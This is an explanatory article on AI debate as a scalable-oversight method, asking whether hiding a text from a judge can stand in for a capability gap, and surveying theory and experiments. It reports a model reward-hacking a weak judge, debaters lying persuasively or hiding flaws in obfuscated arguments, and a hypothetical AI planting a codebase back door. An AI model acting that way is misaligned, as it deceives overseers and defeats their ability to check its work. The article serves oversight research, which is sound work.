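# Information asymmetry as a stand-in for capability gaps in language-model debate experiments

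## What AI debate is for and why it is hard to test

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems whose work people can no longer check themselves. Machine-learning researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Researchers use these methods to get better answers rather than to supervise models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also makes this distinction.

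Debate is one proposal for *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Scalable oversight is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high scores. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot, training will produce answers that merely sound true. Scalable oversight protocols are still research projects, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from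 Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by considering tasks that are increasingly hard for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, that people cannot perform but can judge when they see the result. Supervision is harder still when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to notice. Developers could train a system to point out the flaws, but its objections may also be flawed, so somebody then has to answer them, and the exchange becomes a debate.

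In the resulting game, two equally able agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train a model by having it play against a copy of itself many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go, with winning as the only reward. After training, the model can give users its opening answer without a debate.

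That reward does not refer to truth. Irving and colleagues assume that winning is linked to honesty, and they state this assumption as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a debater who opens with a falsehood loses, because the opponent has both the motive and the means to expose it. Both sides then do best by telling the truth as persuasively as they can. If the claim is false, the same training rewards skilled lying. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

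In an invented example, a hospital manager has the full records of 800 patients and must decide which of two treatments works better. The first debater argues for treatment B because 76% of the patients who had it recovered, against 68% for treatment A. The manager checks the totals, finds them correct and feels ready to decide. The second debater replies that doctors gave B mostly to mild cases, and that A did better among both mild cases (90% recovered, against 85%) and severe ones (60%, against 50%). The manager had all the data from the start but would never have thought of splitting it by severity, though the sums take only a few minutes once somebody suggests it. Because a judge can feel sure too early, as the manager did, the original proposal has a debate run until one side has nothing to add.

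Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes how much such help could achieve in principle. Let H be a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking, formalized as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the judge can settle any question q that can be answered by computing H(q). With a helper who supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which include every problem whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent can then choose a reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further turn adds another such condition. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount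 of memory and unlimited time.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), which the judge could not count. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and Bob picks again. After forty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test that one number.

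Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy, since it assumes flawless debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misapplies the rule. Real people cling to prior beliefs and misread arguments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suspect that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, so that it would work above some threshold of judging ability and make matters worse below it. Debaters can also fall short. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list the obfuscated argument as an unsolved problem. This is a long, wrong argument whose flaw the opposing debater cannot find. Theory does not establish whether real judges and debaters are good enough for debate to work, and experiments that might establish it are awkward to design.

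### Why a test needs an answer key

Debate would be useful for questions that have no other source of truth. Irving and Askell observe that if developers had a reliable answer key, they would train on it and skip the debate. But without a key, experimenters cannot tell whether the judge chose correctly. Researchers therefore test debate on questions that do not need it, because they already know the right answer (the *ground truth*). They keep this answer from the judge and score the judge's verdicts against it.

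An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much depends on the answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and used the reference answers only for measurement. When the model wrote its solutions with no opposing critic, the judge's scores kept rising after the share of correct solutions had begun to fall. Without the reference answers, the model would have appeared to improve steadily.

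The other requirement, which conflicts with the first, is that debaters must know or understand more than the judge. Otherwise, asking the judge directly would work as well. In 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks and could not sustain a debate in ordinary language. Language models have removed that obstacle, but as debaters become more capable, fewer people can certify the right answer. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, illustrates the problem. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with free use of the web got 34% right, when guessing among the four options would give 25%. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts in retrospect considered flawed. GPQA's creators hoped that its difficulty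 would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments", in a passage quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024). Experts do score well above non-experts, but they disagree with the answer key about a quarter of the time, even after the flawed questions are discounted. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where software can check a final answer that took great skill to find.

Irving and Askell add further conditions. Wrong answers must be plausible, or honesty wins for uninteresting reasons. The full case for the right answer must be too long to fit in the debate, or one debater could write out a proof and ignore the opponent. The judge must also be able to check some facts. Two debaters who saw a coin land cannot usefully argue about the result before a judge who has no way to check it. Finally, human debaters must not reveal that they are lying through their tone of voice or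 by taking longer to respond.

### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to study a capability gap while still having an answer key. In *sandwiching*, researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group must get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help. People who cannot code might supervise a coding model, or people who barely know French might supervise a translator from French. The experts can then judge whether the oversight worked, a check that would be missing with a superhuman system.

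Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied that it performs well. Once they are, experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that succeeds at the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade work beyond the level of the best experts. In their own trial, at the AI company Anthropic, they used multiple-choice tests, with fixed answer labels in place of live experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) later made the same simplification for debate.

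The trial involved no debate. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model and answered 100 questions from each of two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU draws on school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY has questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

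On MMLU, the participants did worse than the model because they lacked specialised knowledge. They could understand the QuALITY stories, so Bowman and colleagues put them at a disadvantage by allowing only five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Neither gap was very reliable. On each test, one of the five participants did so well unaided (84% against 57% for the others on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) that Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results. Sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model at the task, and a participant who outscores it does not meet that condition.

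### Ways to build the gap

In debate experiments, researchers have created a gap between debaters and judge by hiding material from the judge, choosing a less able judge, or having human experts argue before laypeople.

In the original debate proposal, Irving and colleagues had no debaters more capable than people, so they created an *information asymmetry* by letting the debaters see material that the judge could not. In their words, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the debaters chose to reveal. The judge identified the right digit for 88.9% of the images, compared with 59.4% when it saw six pixels picked at random. Later experiments applied the same approach to text. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the debaters had read a short story that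 the judge knew only through their arguments and the short excerpts they quoted.

A *capability gap*, by contrast, is a difference in reasoning, knowledge or skill that remains when both sides see the same material. Experimenters usually create one by using a smaller or older language model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own, argue before a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, that solved 12.5%. The gap can also be small. On programming problems, one of their pairs scored 73.7% and 65.2%. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model being trained started slightly below its judge and overtook it during training.

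Using human experts as debaters creates a capability gap between debaters and judge, but these debates are hard to run. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators might get correct answers from experts. Irving and Askell had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science. In one of them, the layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because they didn't know what the judge was thinking, so the next time the judge was allowed to ask questions. Specialists are also scarce and expensive, and most have spent their careers learning to explain the truth, which prepares them poorly for defending a falsehood. Recent models can take the experts' place. Carro, Mester and colleagues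 (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technical questions before non-expert people, with no source text to hide from them.

Shah and colleagues call simulating the future capability gap the "core difficulty" of this research, and they find drawbacks in both of the most common designs. One hides information from the judge but leaves the judge's reasoning intact, whereas people who supervise a superhuman system would probably face debaters who also reason and persuade better than they do. The other uses a weaker model as the judge, which may capture more of that situation. But the weaker model may be unable to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts largely noise, and a small model may fall short of a large one in different ways than people will fall short of superhuman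 AI. Kenton and colleagues held in 2024 that the gap should ideally come from differences in several capabilities, not from information alone.

Most experiments from 2023 to 2025 nevertheless hid a text from the judge. A judge who has not read the story may need only the right passage, whereas the hospital manager had every record and needed an idea. The value of these experiments depends on whether an information asymmetry can stand in for a capability gap, that is, whether debate's success in supplying the passage is evidence that it could also supply the idea.

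## Missing information and missing ability

A simple way to tell an information gap from a capability gap is to give the judge everything the debaters have and time to go through it. This closes an information gap, because the judge can then find the answer alone, but it leaves a capability gap in place. A judge who sees the whole handwritten digit no longer needs debaters to pick out six pixels. The hospital manager, by contrast, had all 800 patient records from the start and still nearly chose the wrong treatment.

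The test gives a clear result only if the judge's time is fixed. Ten seconds with a novel hardly helps a judge, while a student who has ten years with a university library may become an expert. Some gaps also fall between missing information and missing ability. Knowledge that a model absorbed in training usually counts as capability, since nobody can teach it to a judge in an afternoon. Shah and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and rate its intuitive grasp of proteins far above any person's. A biologist would not acquire that grasp by reading AlphaFold's training data.

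Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made much the same distinction between experimental designs and added a symmetric design, in which the judge and debaters are the same model and have the same material. If one model plays every role in a hidden-text debate, giving the judge the text makes the debate symmetric, and the debaters can then offer only the opinion of an equally capable model that has read the same text.

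The way researchers chose questions for hidden-text debates more or less guaranteed that the gap would close. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both used the hard part of QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories. Most people got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but everyone who had unlimited time got them right. Any careful reader can answer them, so the judge's only serious handicap is not having read the story.

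### A hidden story and a visible proof

Suppose a judge who has not read a science-fiction story must decide whether its captain knew before the launch that the engine was faulty. The honest debater quotes a sentence in which the captain reads the engineer's report the night before and locks it in a drawer, and software confirms that the sentence is in the text. Anyone who reads English can understand the quote, and it moves the judge from even odds to near certainty. The judge could not have arrived at that sentence by thinking, however long or well.

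The quote might mislead if, say, the report was about a different ship. The opponent can then quote the line that shows this, and again the judge only has to read it. Each quote gives the judge another true sentence, and if the debate went on long enough, the judge would have read the whole story. Michael and colleagues saw that debaters could close the gap entirely this way, so they deducted a little from the judge's score for every extra round. In their debates between people, debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

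Irving and colleagues imagine a proof with nothing hidden from the judge, but it runs to thousands of pages in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, an intermediate result on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. By calling the lemma the *first* mistake, Alice has accepted everything before it, including the theorem and the definition, so after two moves the debate is only about whether the lemma follows from them.

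Alice's objection showed the judge where to look but added no new fact, because page 1729 had been available all along. Knowing where to look helps only if the judge can tell what is wrong there. Irving and colleagues think a judge may sometimes be able to do this without understanding the subject. Their example is the "free functor from sets to groups", an object in category theory, an abstract field of mathematics. If both debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, then a judge who knows none of these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique. But Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this unsettling. People may be poor at checking logic when they do not know the words, and a debater might hide a flaw in a step that looks sound.

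The two kinds of help also differ in how they are checked. A program verifies the quote, but only the judge can check an alleged error, and a judge who cannot follow the step cannot tell a false alarm from a real error. When Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the whole problem, a single critique supplied most of debate's benefit, but only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the objection instead of merely noting it. A program can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language, but then no debate is needed.

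Judges who lack information also tend to know that they lack it. Before the arguments began, Michael and colleagues' judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. A judge who lacks ability may not realize it. The hospital manager felt ready to decide, and someone reading a flawed proof may find every step convincing. The honest debater then has to change the judge's mind, which is harder than persuading a judge who has not yet formed a belief.

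### Limited judges in theory

In Irving and colleagues' version of the complexity-theory model behind debate, the judge sees the full question and lacks only computing power, while the debaters have unlimited computing power. By the test above, this is a capability gap, although a narrow one, since ability here means the number of steps a judge can carry out.

The board game Go shows how a judge who has all the information but lacks the ability to evaluate it can still get the right answer. A novice sees every stone but cannot tell which move is best, because that depends on a tree of possible continuations too large for anyone to write out. But the novice can watch two very strong players finish the game and then count the score. The game follows only one path through the tree, but it is evidence about the others because each player would have left that path if a better one had been available.

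The PSPACE result generalises this. If both debaters always make their best move, a judge who can check small steps can settle questions whose full working would be exponentially long, as in the prime-counting example.

The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also points out. If their computing power is limited, a liar may be able to build, with little computation, an argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid this difficulty for a narrower class of problems. In their protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge's work is also small, which is why the protocols are called "doubly efficient".

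The motivating case is a long legal contract drafted by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read the whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of the work, the other names one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For work of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

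People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to noisy judgements. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and a debater reviews the studies. The debater leaves one study out and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent objects at this point, raters vote only on that study, and the debater wins if the result is close enough to three quarters. The number of votes does not depend on the length of the review, provided that small errors in individual judgements cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. But with the constants printed in the protocol, one objection takes millions of votes, even when the conclusion is no more sensitive to error than the judgements it depends on. The theorem is about how the number of votes grows, and the constants only have to make the proof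 work.

These theorems cover only work that a person could have checked by reading all of it. A judge with the whole contract and enough time to read it would no longer be at a disadvantage. Although the paper belongs to the theory of overseeing superhuman systems, the judge's limitation is reading time, as it is with the hidden story. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that very powerful systems may do work that has no written record a person could check at any feasible length, and they leave that case open.

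### Counting what the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) directly measure how much human oversight a debate requires. Their *Debate Query Complexity* is the smallest number of bits, from the question or the debate, that a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly when the honest debater plays perfectly and the liar may do anything. The debaters may write as much as they like, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

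A circuit can represent the calculation behind an answer as a network of small logical steps called gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits in total for a circuit with s gates.

The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out the calculation by which a judge who had read everything would have reached a verdict, and Bob points out one faulty step in it. A judge who could decide the debate by reading all of it can therefore decide by reading a tiny part. The questions a judge can settle this way, with a number of reads proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed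 advice string added for each question length.

If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n of them, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has fewer than 2ᵏ positions it could ever read. For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 reads, which is close to this minimum. By their formula, checking a calculation of a trillion steps takes about 43 reads, which is still very few.

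They assume debaters with unlimited power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models show anything like this saving and how the count changes when the judge has to make value judgements. Deciding whether a contract clause is fair takes skill that reading a bit does not.

### The hidden text as a reading limit

In a hidden-text debate about a story, the judge has to decide from a few excerpts because the rest is hidden, whereas the judge in the Debate Query Complexity theorem could read everything but doesn't need to. The experiment therefore tests the part of the theory about inspection, namely whether two opponents will point the judge to the few passages that matter and whether the judge can reach the right verdict from those passages alone.

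The theorem matches story debates only loosely. In the theorem, Alice commits in writing to every step, so a false conclusion must rest on a false step that Bob can point to. Nobody writes out a complete derivation of why a captain behaved as she did, so a liar in a story debate can offer a loose interpretation and adjust it when an awkward quote appears. The judge in the theorem can also look up any bit of the question, whereas the judge of a story debate sees only what the debaters quote.

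Kovařík and Carey (2019) give a closer model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They describe the world as a long list of facts, of which the debaters know all and the judge knows none. At each turn a debater reveals one fact. The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is and reasons perfectly from each revealed fact, but will hear only N facts from each side. The judge therefore lacks information but not ability. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best strategy for both debaters is to give the true answer whenever it depends on N facts or fewer, since either debater could then reveal all of them without the other's help. When the answer depends on more than N facts, truth-telling is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy.

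The guarantee that the truth wins does not cover most useful experiments. Irving and Askell wanted questions for which the full case is too long to fit in the debate, and Michael and colleagues dropped questions that a reader could answer from one or two sentences. Whether the truth still wins then depends on how the evidence supports the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent has produced a research paper and its code, and one of the paper's claims holds if most of the existing studies support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the studies. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds she counted, each pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false report, so a few checks are enough. But if Alice says that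 50 studies out of 99 support the claim, a single false report among the 50 would mean the claim is false, and Bob might have to check them all. Li and colleagues let Bob win outright if he shows that Alice's case is this fragile.

A judge can easily answer a question about a story from a few excerpts if a single scene decides it, but will find it hard if the answer depends on weighing many small hints. The share of the text that the debaters reveal does not distinguish these two cases.

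Neither the theorems nor the hidden-text experiments show what happens when debaters narrow a dispute to one step and the judge cannot assess it. The theorems assume that the judge gets this last small step right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, and Li and colleagues after them, represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that anyone can consult and whose answers define what is correct. The 2023 paper describes judges who are wrong on some questions as an unsolved problem. In a story debate, the last step is usually understanding a passage of ordinary prose, which the judge can do about as well as anyone.

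### The case for the stand-in

Much real oversight fails for lack of time. A programmer reviewing an AI system's changes to a large codebase may be able to understand any given file but not have time to read them all. The log of an agent that ran overnight may be longer than a novel. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens, "especially at machine scale and speed". They add that systems with no more than human abilities, running very fast and in large numbers, could achieve things qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. Anyone supervising such systems would be in a similar position to the judge who has not read the story.

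In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues wanted debate to handle questions that come with too much material to show anyone, such as a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. They suggested that debaters reveal small parts of it, provided that what they reveal cannot be false. Verified quotes meet that condition, and they would work equally well for code and logs, where a program can confirm that a line is in the file. On this view, a story that takes half an hour to read is a scaled-down version of a real problem. Michael and colleagues saw the small share of text that debaters revealed as a promising sign for questions that draw on far larger bodies of knowledge.

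The experiments restrict the judge's access to information more than practice does in one respect. A programmer who distrusts both debaters can open a file that neither has mentioned. In the experiments where a story is hidden from the judge, the judge can ask a debater for more information, at least in some versions, but cannot read the story directly.

### The case against it

The judge in these studies reasons about as well as the debaters. Khan and colleagues describe their non-experts as lacking the text but "otherwise as capable". In Michael and colleagues' experiments, the same group of 19 people supplied both the debaters and the judges. No debater can make an argument that the judge is unable to follow, so these experiments don't test the most worrying kind of opponent, a liar who reasons much better than the judge. Khan and colleagues also tried weaker models as judges of hidden-text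 debates. Those judges lacked the story and were also less skilled, so it is hard to tell whether debate made up for the missing information or the missing ability.

Kenton and colleagues call the limit on the judge artificial because they expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Carro and colleagues add persuasion, and object that hiding a text from the judge reduces these differences to one factor. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how their own result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to differences in reasoning and persuasion. They also point to knowledge that comes from a great many examples, such as an expert's intuition or a speaker's feel for a language. A debater with such knowledge may be right but have no short passage to quote as evidence.

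Suppose the reviewer of the codebase cannot program. An AI system has planted a back door, and the honest debater quotes the exact line that opens it. Software confirms that the line is there. The reviewer now has the decisive evidence but cannot tell whether the line is a back door or, as the other debater claims, routine error handling. The reviewer needs an explanation, and no quote-checker can certify that an explanation is sound. Overseers of large technical projects often have more material than they can read and also lack the skill to understand some of it. A hidden-text experiment reproduces only the first of these difficulties.

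This limits how far the results can support an argument that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might make such an argument. One assumption is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that people would actually judge. Good performance by judges on short stories supports that assumption for questions whose evidence is easy to understand, but offers little support for it in advanced mathematics or security engineering.

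The two cases are compatible because they concern different stages of a debate. The debaters must first find the place the answer depends on, and the judge must then decide what it shows. Hidden-text experiments test the search realistically, since each debater has a reason to hide what the other wants to show. If debate failed even when the judge could understand any passage shown, there would be little reason to expect it to work for a proof. Success is weaker evidence, because a judge who can interpret a sentence about a captain's drawer may still be unable to follow page 1729 of a proof.

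## How a hidden-text debate is run and why researchers chose it

### Digits and pixels

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment that hid material from the judge, using handwritten digits. They trained the judge beforehand on a few bright pixels picked at random and did not train it further once the debates began.

One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and both had to declare their digit at the start. They took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time, and neither could misreport a pixel. The judge then decided which of the two digits was more likely, and the program arguing for that digit won. With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of images, while the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%.

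Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. This offsets the advantage that the debate might seem to give the judge, who chose between only two digits in a debate but among ten on its own.

Declaring the digit in advance helped the honest program considerably. Without the declaration, the liar won whenever the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could switch digits to suit the pixels already revealed. The honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Later experiments with text also had each debater defend a single assigned answer throughout.

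The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because debaters could reveal only bright pixels. A dark spot where an 8 should have a stroke would have proved that the digit was not an 8, but the honest program could not reveal one. Debates about stories have a similar limit, since a debater can quote a line from the story but cannot use a quote to show that a line is absent.

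Both programs picked their pixels with a search method from game-playing software, and neither had learned to debate. For each move, a program tried 10,000 continuations, using the judge to evaluate how each would end. The experiment therefore measured what near-perfect players could achieve with a simple judge whose verdicts they could check in advance.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued in words over whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal one pixel. In informal games, the honest player usually won. The one-pixel limit was less restrictive than it sounds, because if a player falsely said that a pixel was green, the opponent could reveal it and win. An opponent who didn't challenge the claim was in effect agreeing with it. They also suggested a very small hidden-text debate, a similar game using a Wikipedia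 page that the judge could not see and a budget of one word.

### Judges who could skim the story

The first experiments with stories only partly hid them from the judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read stories from QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with up to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, could open the full story but had only 90 seconds for it and everything else on the screen.

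Judges saw the story alone, the story with the writers' excerpts, or the story with both excerpts and arguments, depending on the round. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The excerpts helped, while the arguments had no clear effect. Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

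One possible reason was that the writers had worked separately, so they couldn't point out flaws in the opposing argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of rebuttals by new writers. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the 16 best of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement with the story open. Judges could abstain. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with excerpts alone and 72.2% with excerpts, arguments and rebuttals. When a new bonus scheme made abstaining the better choice unless judges were at least 75% sure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

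After rereading a sample of the arguments, Parrish and colleagues suspected that some questions did not suit debate. A writer defending a plainly false answer had to twist or invent facts. The two sides were more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers could be partly right.

Michael and colleagues, whose debates did help judges a year later, offer another explanation. A judge who can open the story may learn more by skimming it than by reading two people's arguments about it, and so give the arguments little attention. In their own experiment, the judge saw only what the debaters quoted. But they also let the judge ask questions and extend the debate for as many rounds as needed, and they sampled the debate questions differently, so the better result can't be attributed to hiding the story alone.

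Hiding the story also changes what counts as a success. Judges who could skim the story were right about 70% of the time without any arguments, so the arguments had to improve on what a fairly good reader could do alone. A judge who can't see the story starts close to 50% accuracy, so almost any reliable evidence helps.

### Trials with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues explain in an appendix why they chose a hidden text. They considered three set-ups. In a *capability-asymmetric* debate, the judge is a weaker model, and debate has to beat the answers that this model gives by itself. In a *symmetric* debate, one model plays every part, and debate has to beat that model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In an *information-asymmetric* debate, such as one with a hidden text, the main comparison is with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. The choice of set-up therefore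 also affects how hard the baseline is to beat, because a capable model's own answers are difficult to improve on when nothing is hidden from it.

Khan and colleagues had tried both set-ups without a hidden text, and neither worked. In the symmetric trials, GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, argued both sides of questions from ten public benchmarks before a GPT-4 judge. On nine of the ten benchmarks, debate scored lower than GPT-4 alone with the best of several standard prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

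GPT-4 had been getting more than 70% of such questions right without help, which left little room for debate to improve its accuracy. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They had the impression that the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case, but they give no figures. A symmetric debate needs questions that the model gets wrong as a judge but can explain as a debater, and these were hard to find.

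In the capability-asymmetric trials, GPT-4 debated and Claude 2, a weaker model from Anthropic, judged. On tests such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than when answering directly. Khan and colleagues guessed that Claude 2 could not weigh arguments well enough, and they recommended repeating the trials once stronger models came out.

Hiding a text avoided both problems. A judge that has not seen the story cannot ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge. The judge also doesn't have to be a weak model to be at a disadvantage, so researchers can use the strongest model available. Khan and colleagues found this important because weaker judges were easily swayed by trivial features of an argument and gave confusing results. A long story also contains quotes that seem to support either side, which made debaters less likely to concede when they had the wrong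 answer.

Radhakrishnan (2023) made the same choice for a similar reason in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The aim was to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research at all. Radhakrishnan thought that experiments with a capability gap would probably be more relevant to the eventual problem, but that hidden-information tasks were "more likely to get off the ground with current models". Even with a hidden text, the models of the time needed a simple format. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, they had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write a single opening statement without seeing the other side's.

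These reasons are about what would work in 2023. They are a good reason to start with a hidden text, but they are not evidence that a hidden text behaves like a capability gap.

### An objection from Ryan Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the paper by Khan and colleagues but thought its abstract claimed too much in stating that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". He wanted that sentence to mention that the finding came from QuALITY, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges.

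Greenblatt also raised a problem of selection. Because debate had apparently failed on other tasks, Greenblatt argued, readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case where debate works well, not that they had picked an interesting task and debate had turned out to work on it. Greenblatt suggested a more natural test that would use physics questions and a notably weaker judge, and compare debate with letting the judge solve the problem alone. Greenblatt still considered the design reasonable and attributed the failures to the models. In Greenblatt's view, GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge a debate, while Claude and GPT-4 were too close to the debaters in ability to show any effect.

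Dan Valentine, who ran the paper's experiments with human judges, largely agreed and promised to qualify the abstract, which now names QuALITY. Valentine did not consider the failed trials strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any models. A transcript seemed mostly to add noise when the judge was already likely to be right.

Valentine then proposed that, once GPT-5 existed, researchers should have it debate with nothing hidden from a GPT-4 judge, on tasks where GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4. If the debates did not raise GPT-4's score above what it achieved unaided, Valentine would think less of debate. Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments with two Gemini models follow the same plan.

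### One debate from start to finish

The experiments with stories differ in who debates, what the judge can see and how much each side may write.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge's view of the story | Exchange | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | 500 characters, plus up to three excerpts of 250 characters |
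| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | All of it, for five minutes per judgement | An argument and a rebuttal per side | The same arguments, plus rebuttals |
| Michael and colleagues | People, or GPT-4 | Quotes only | As many rounds as the judge wants | 750 characters a turn, of which 250 may be quotes |
| Radhakrishnan | Versions of Claude 2 | Quotes only | One statement per side | No limit on quotes |
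| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Quotes only | Three rounds | 150 words a turn |

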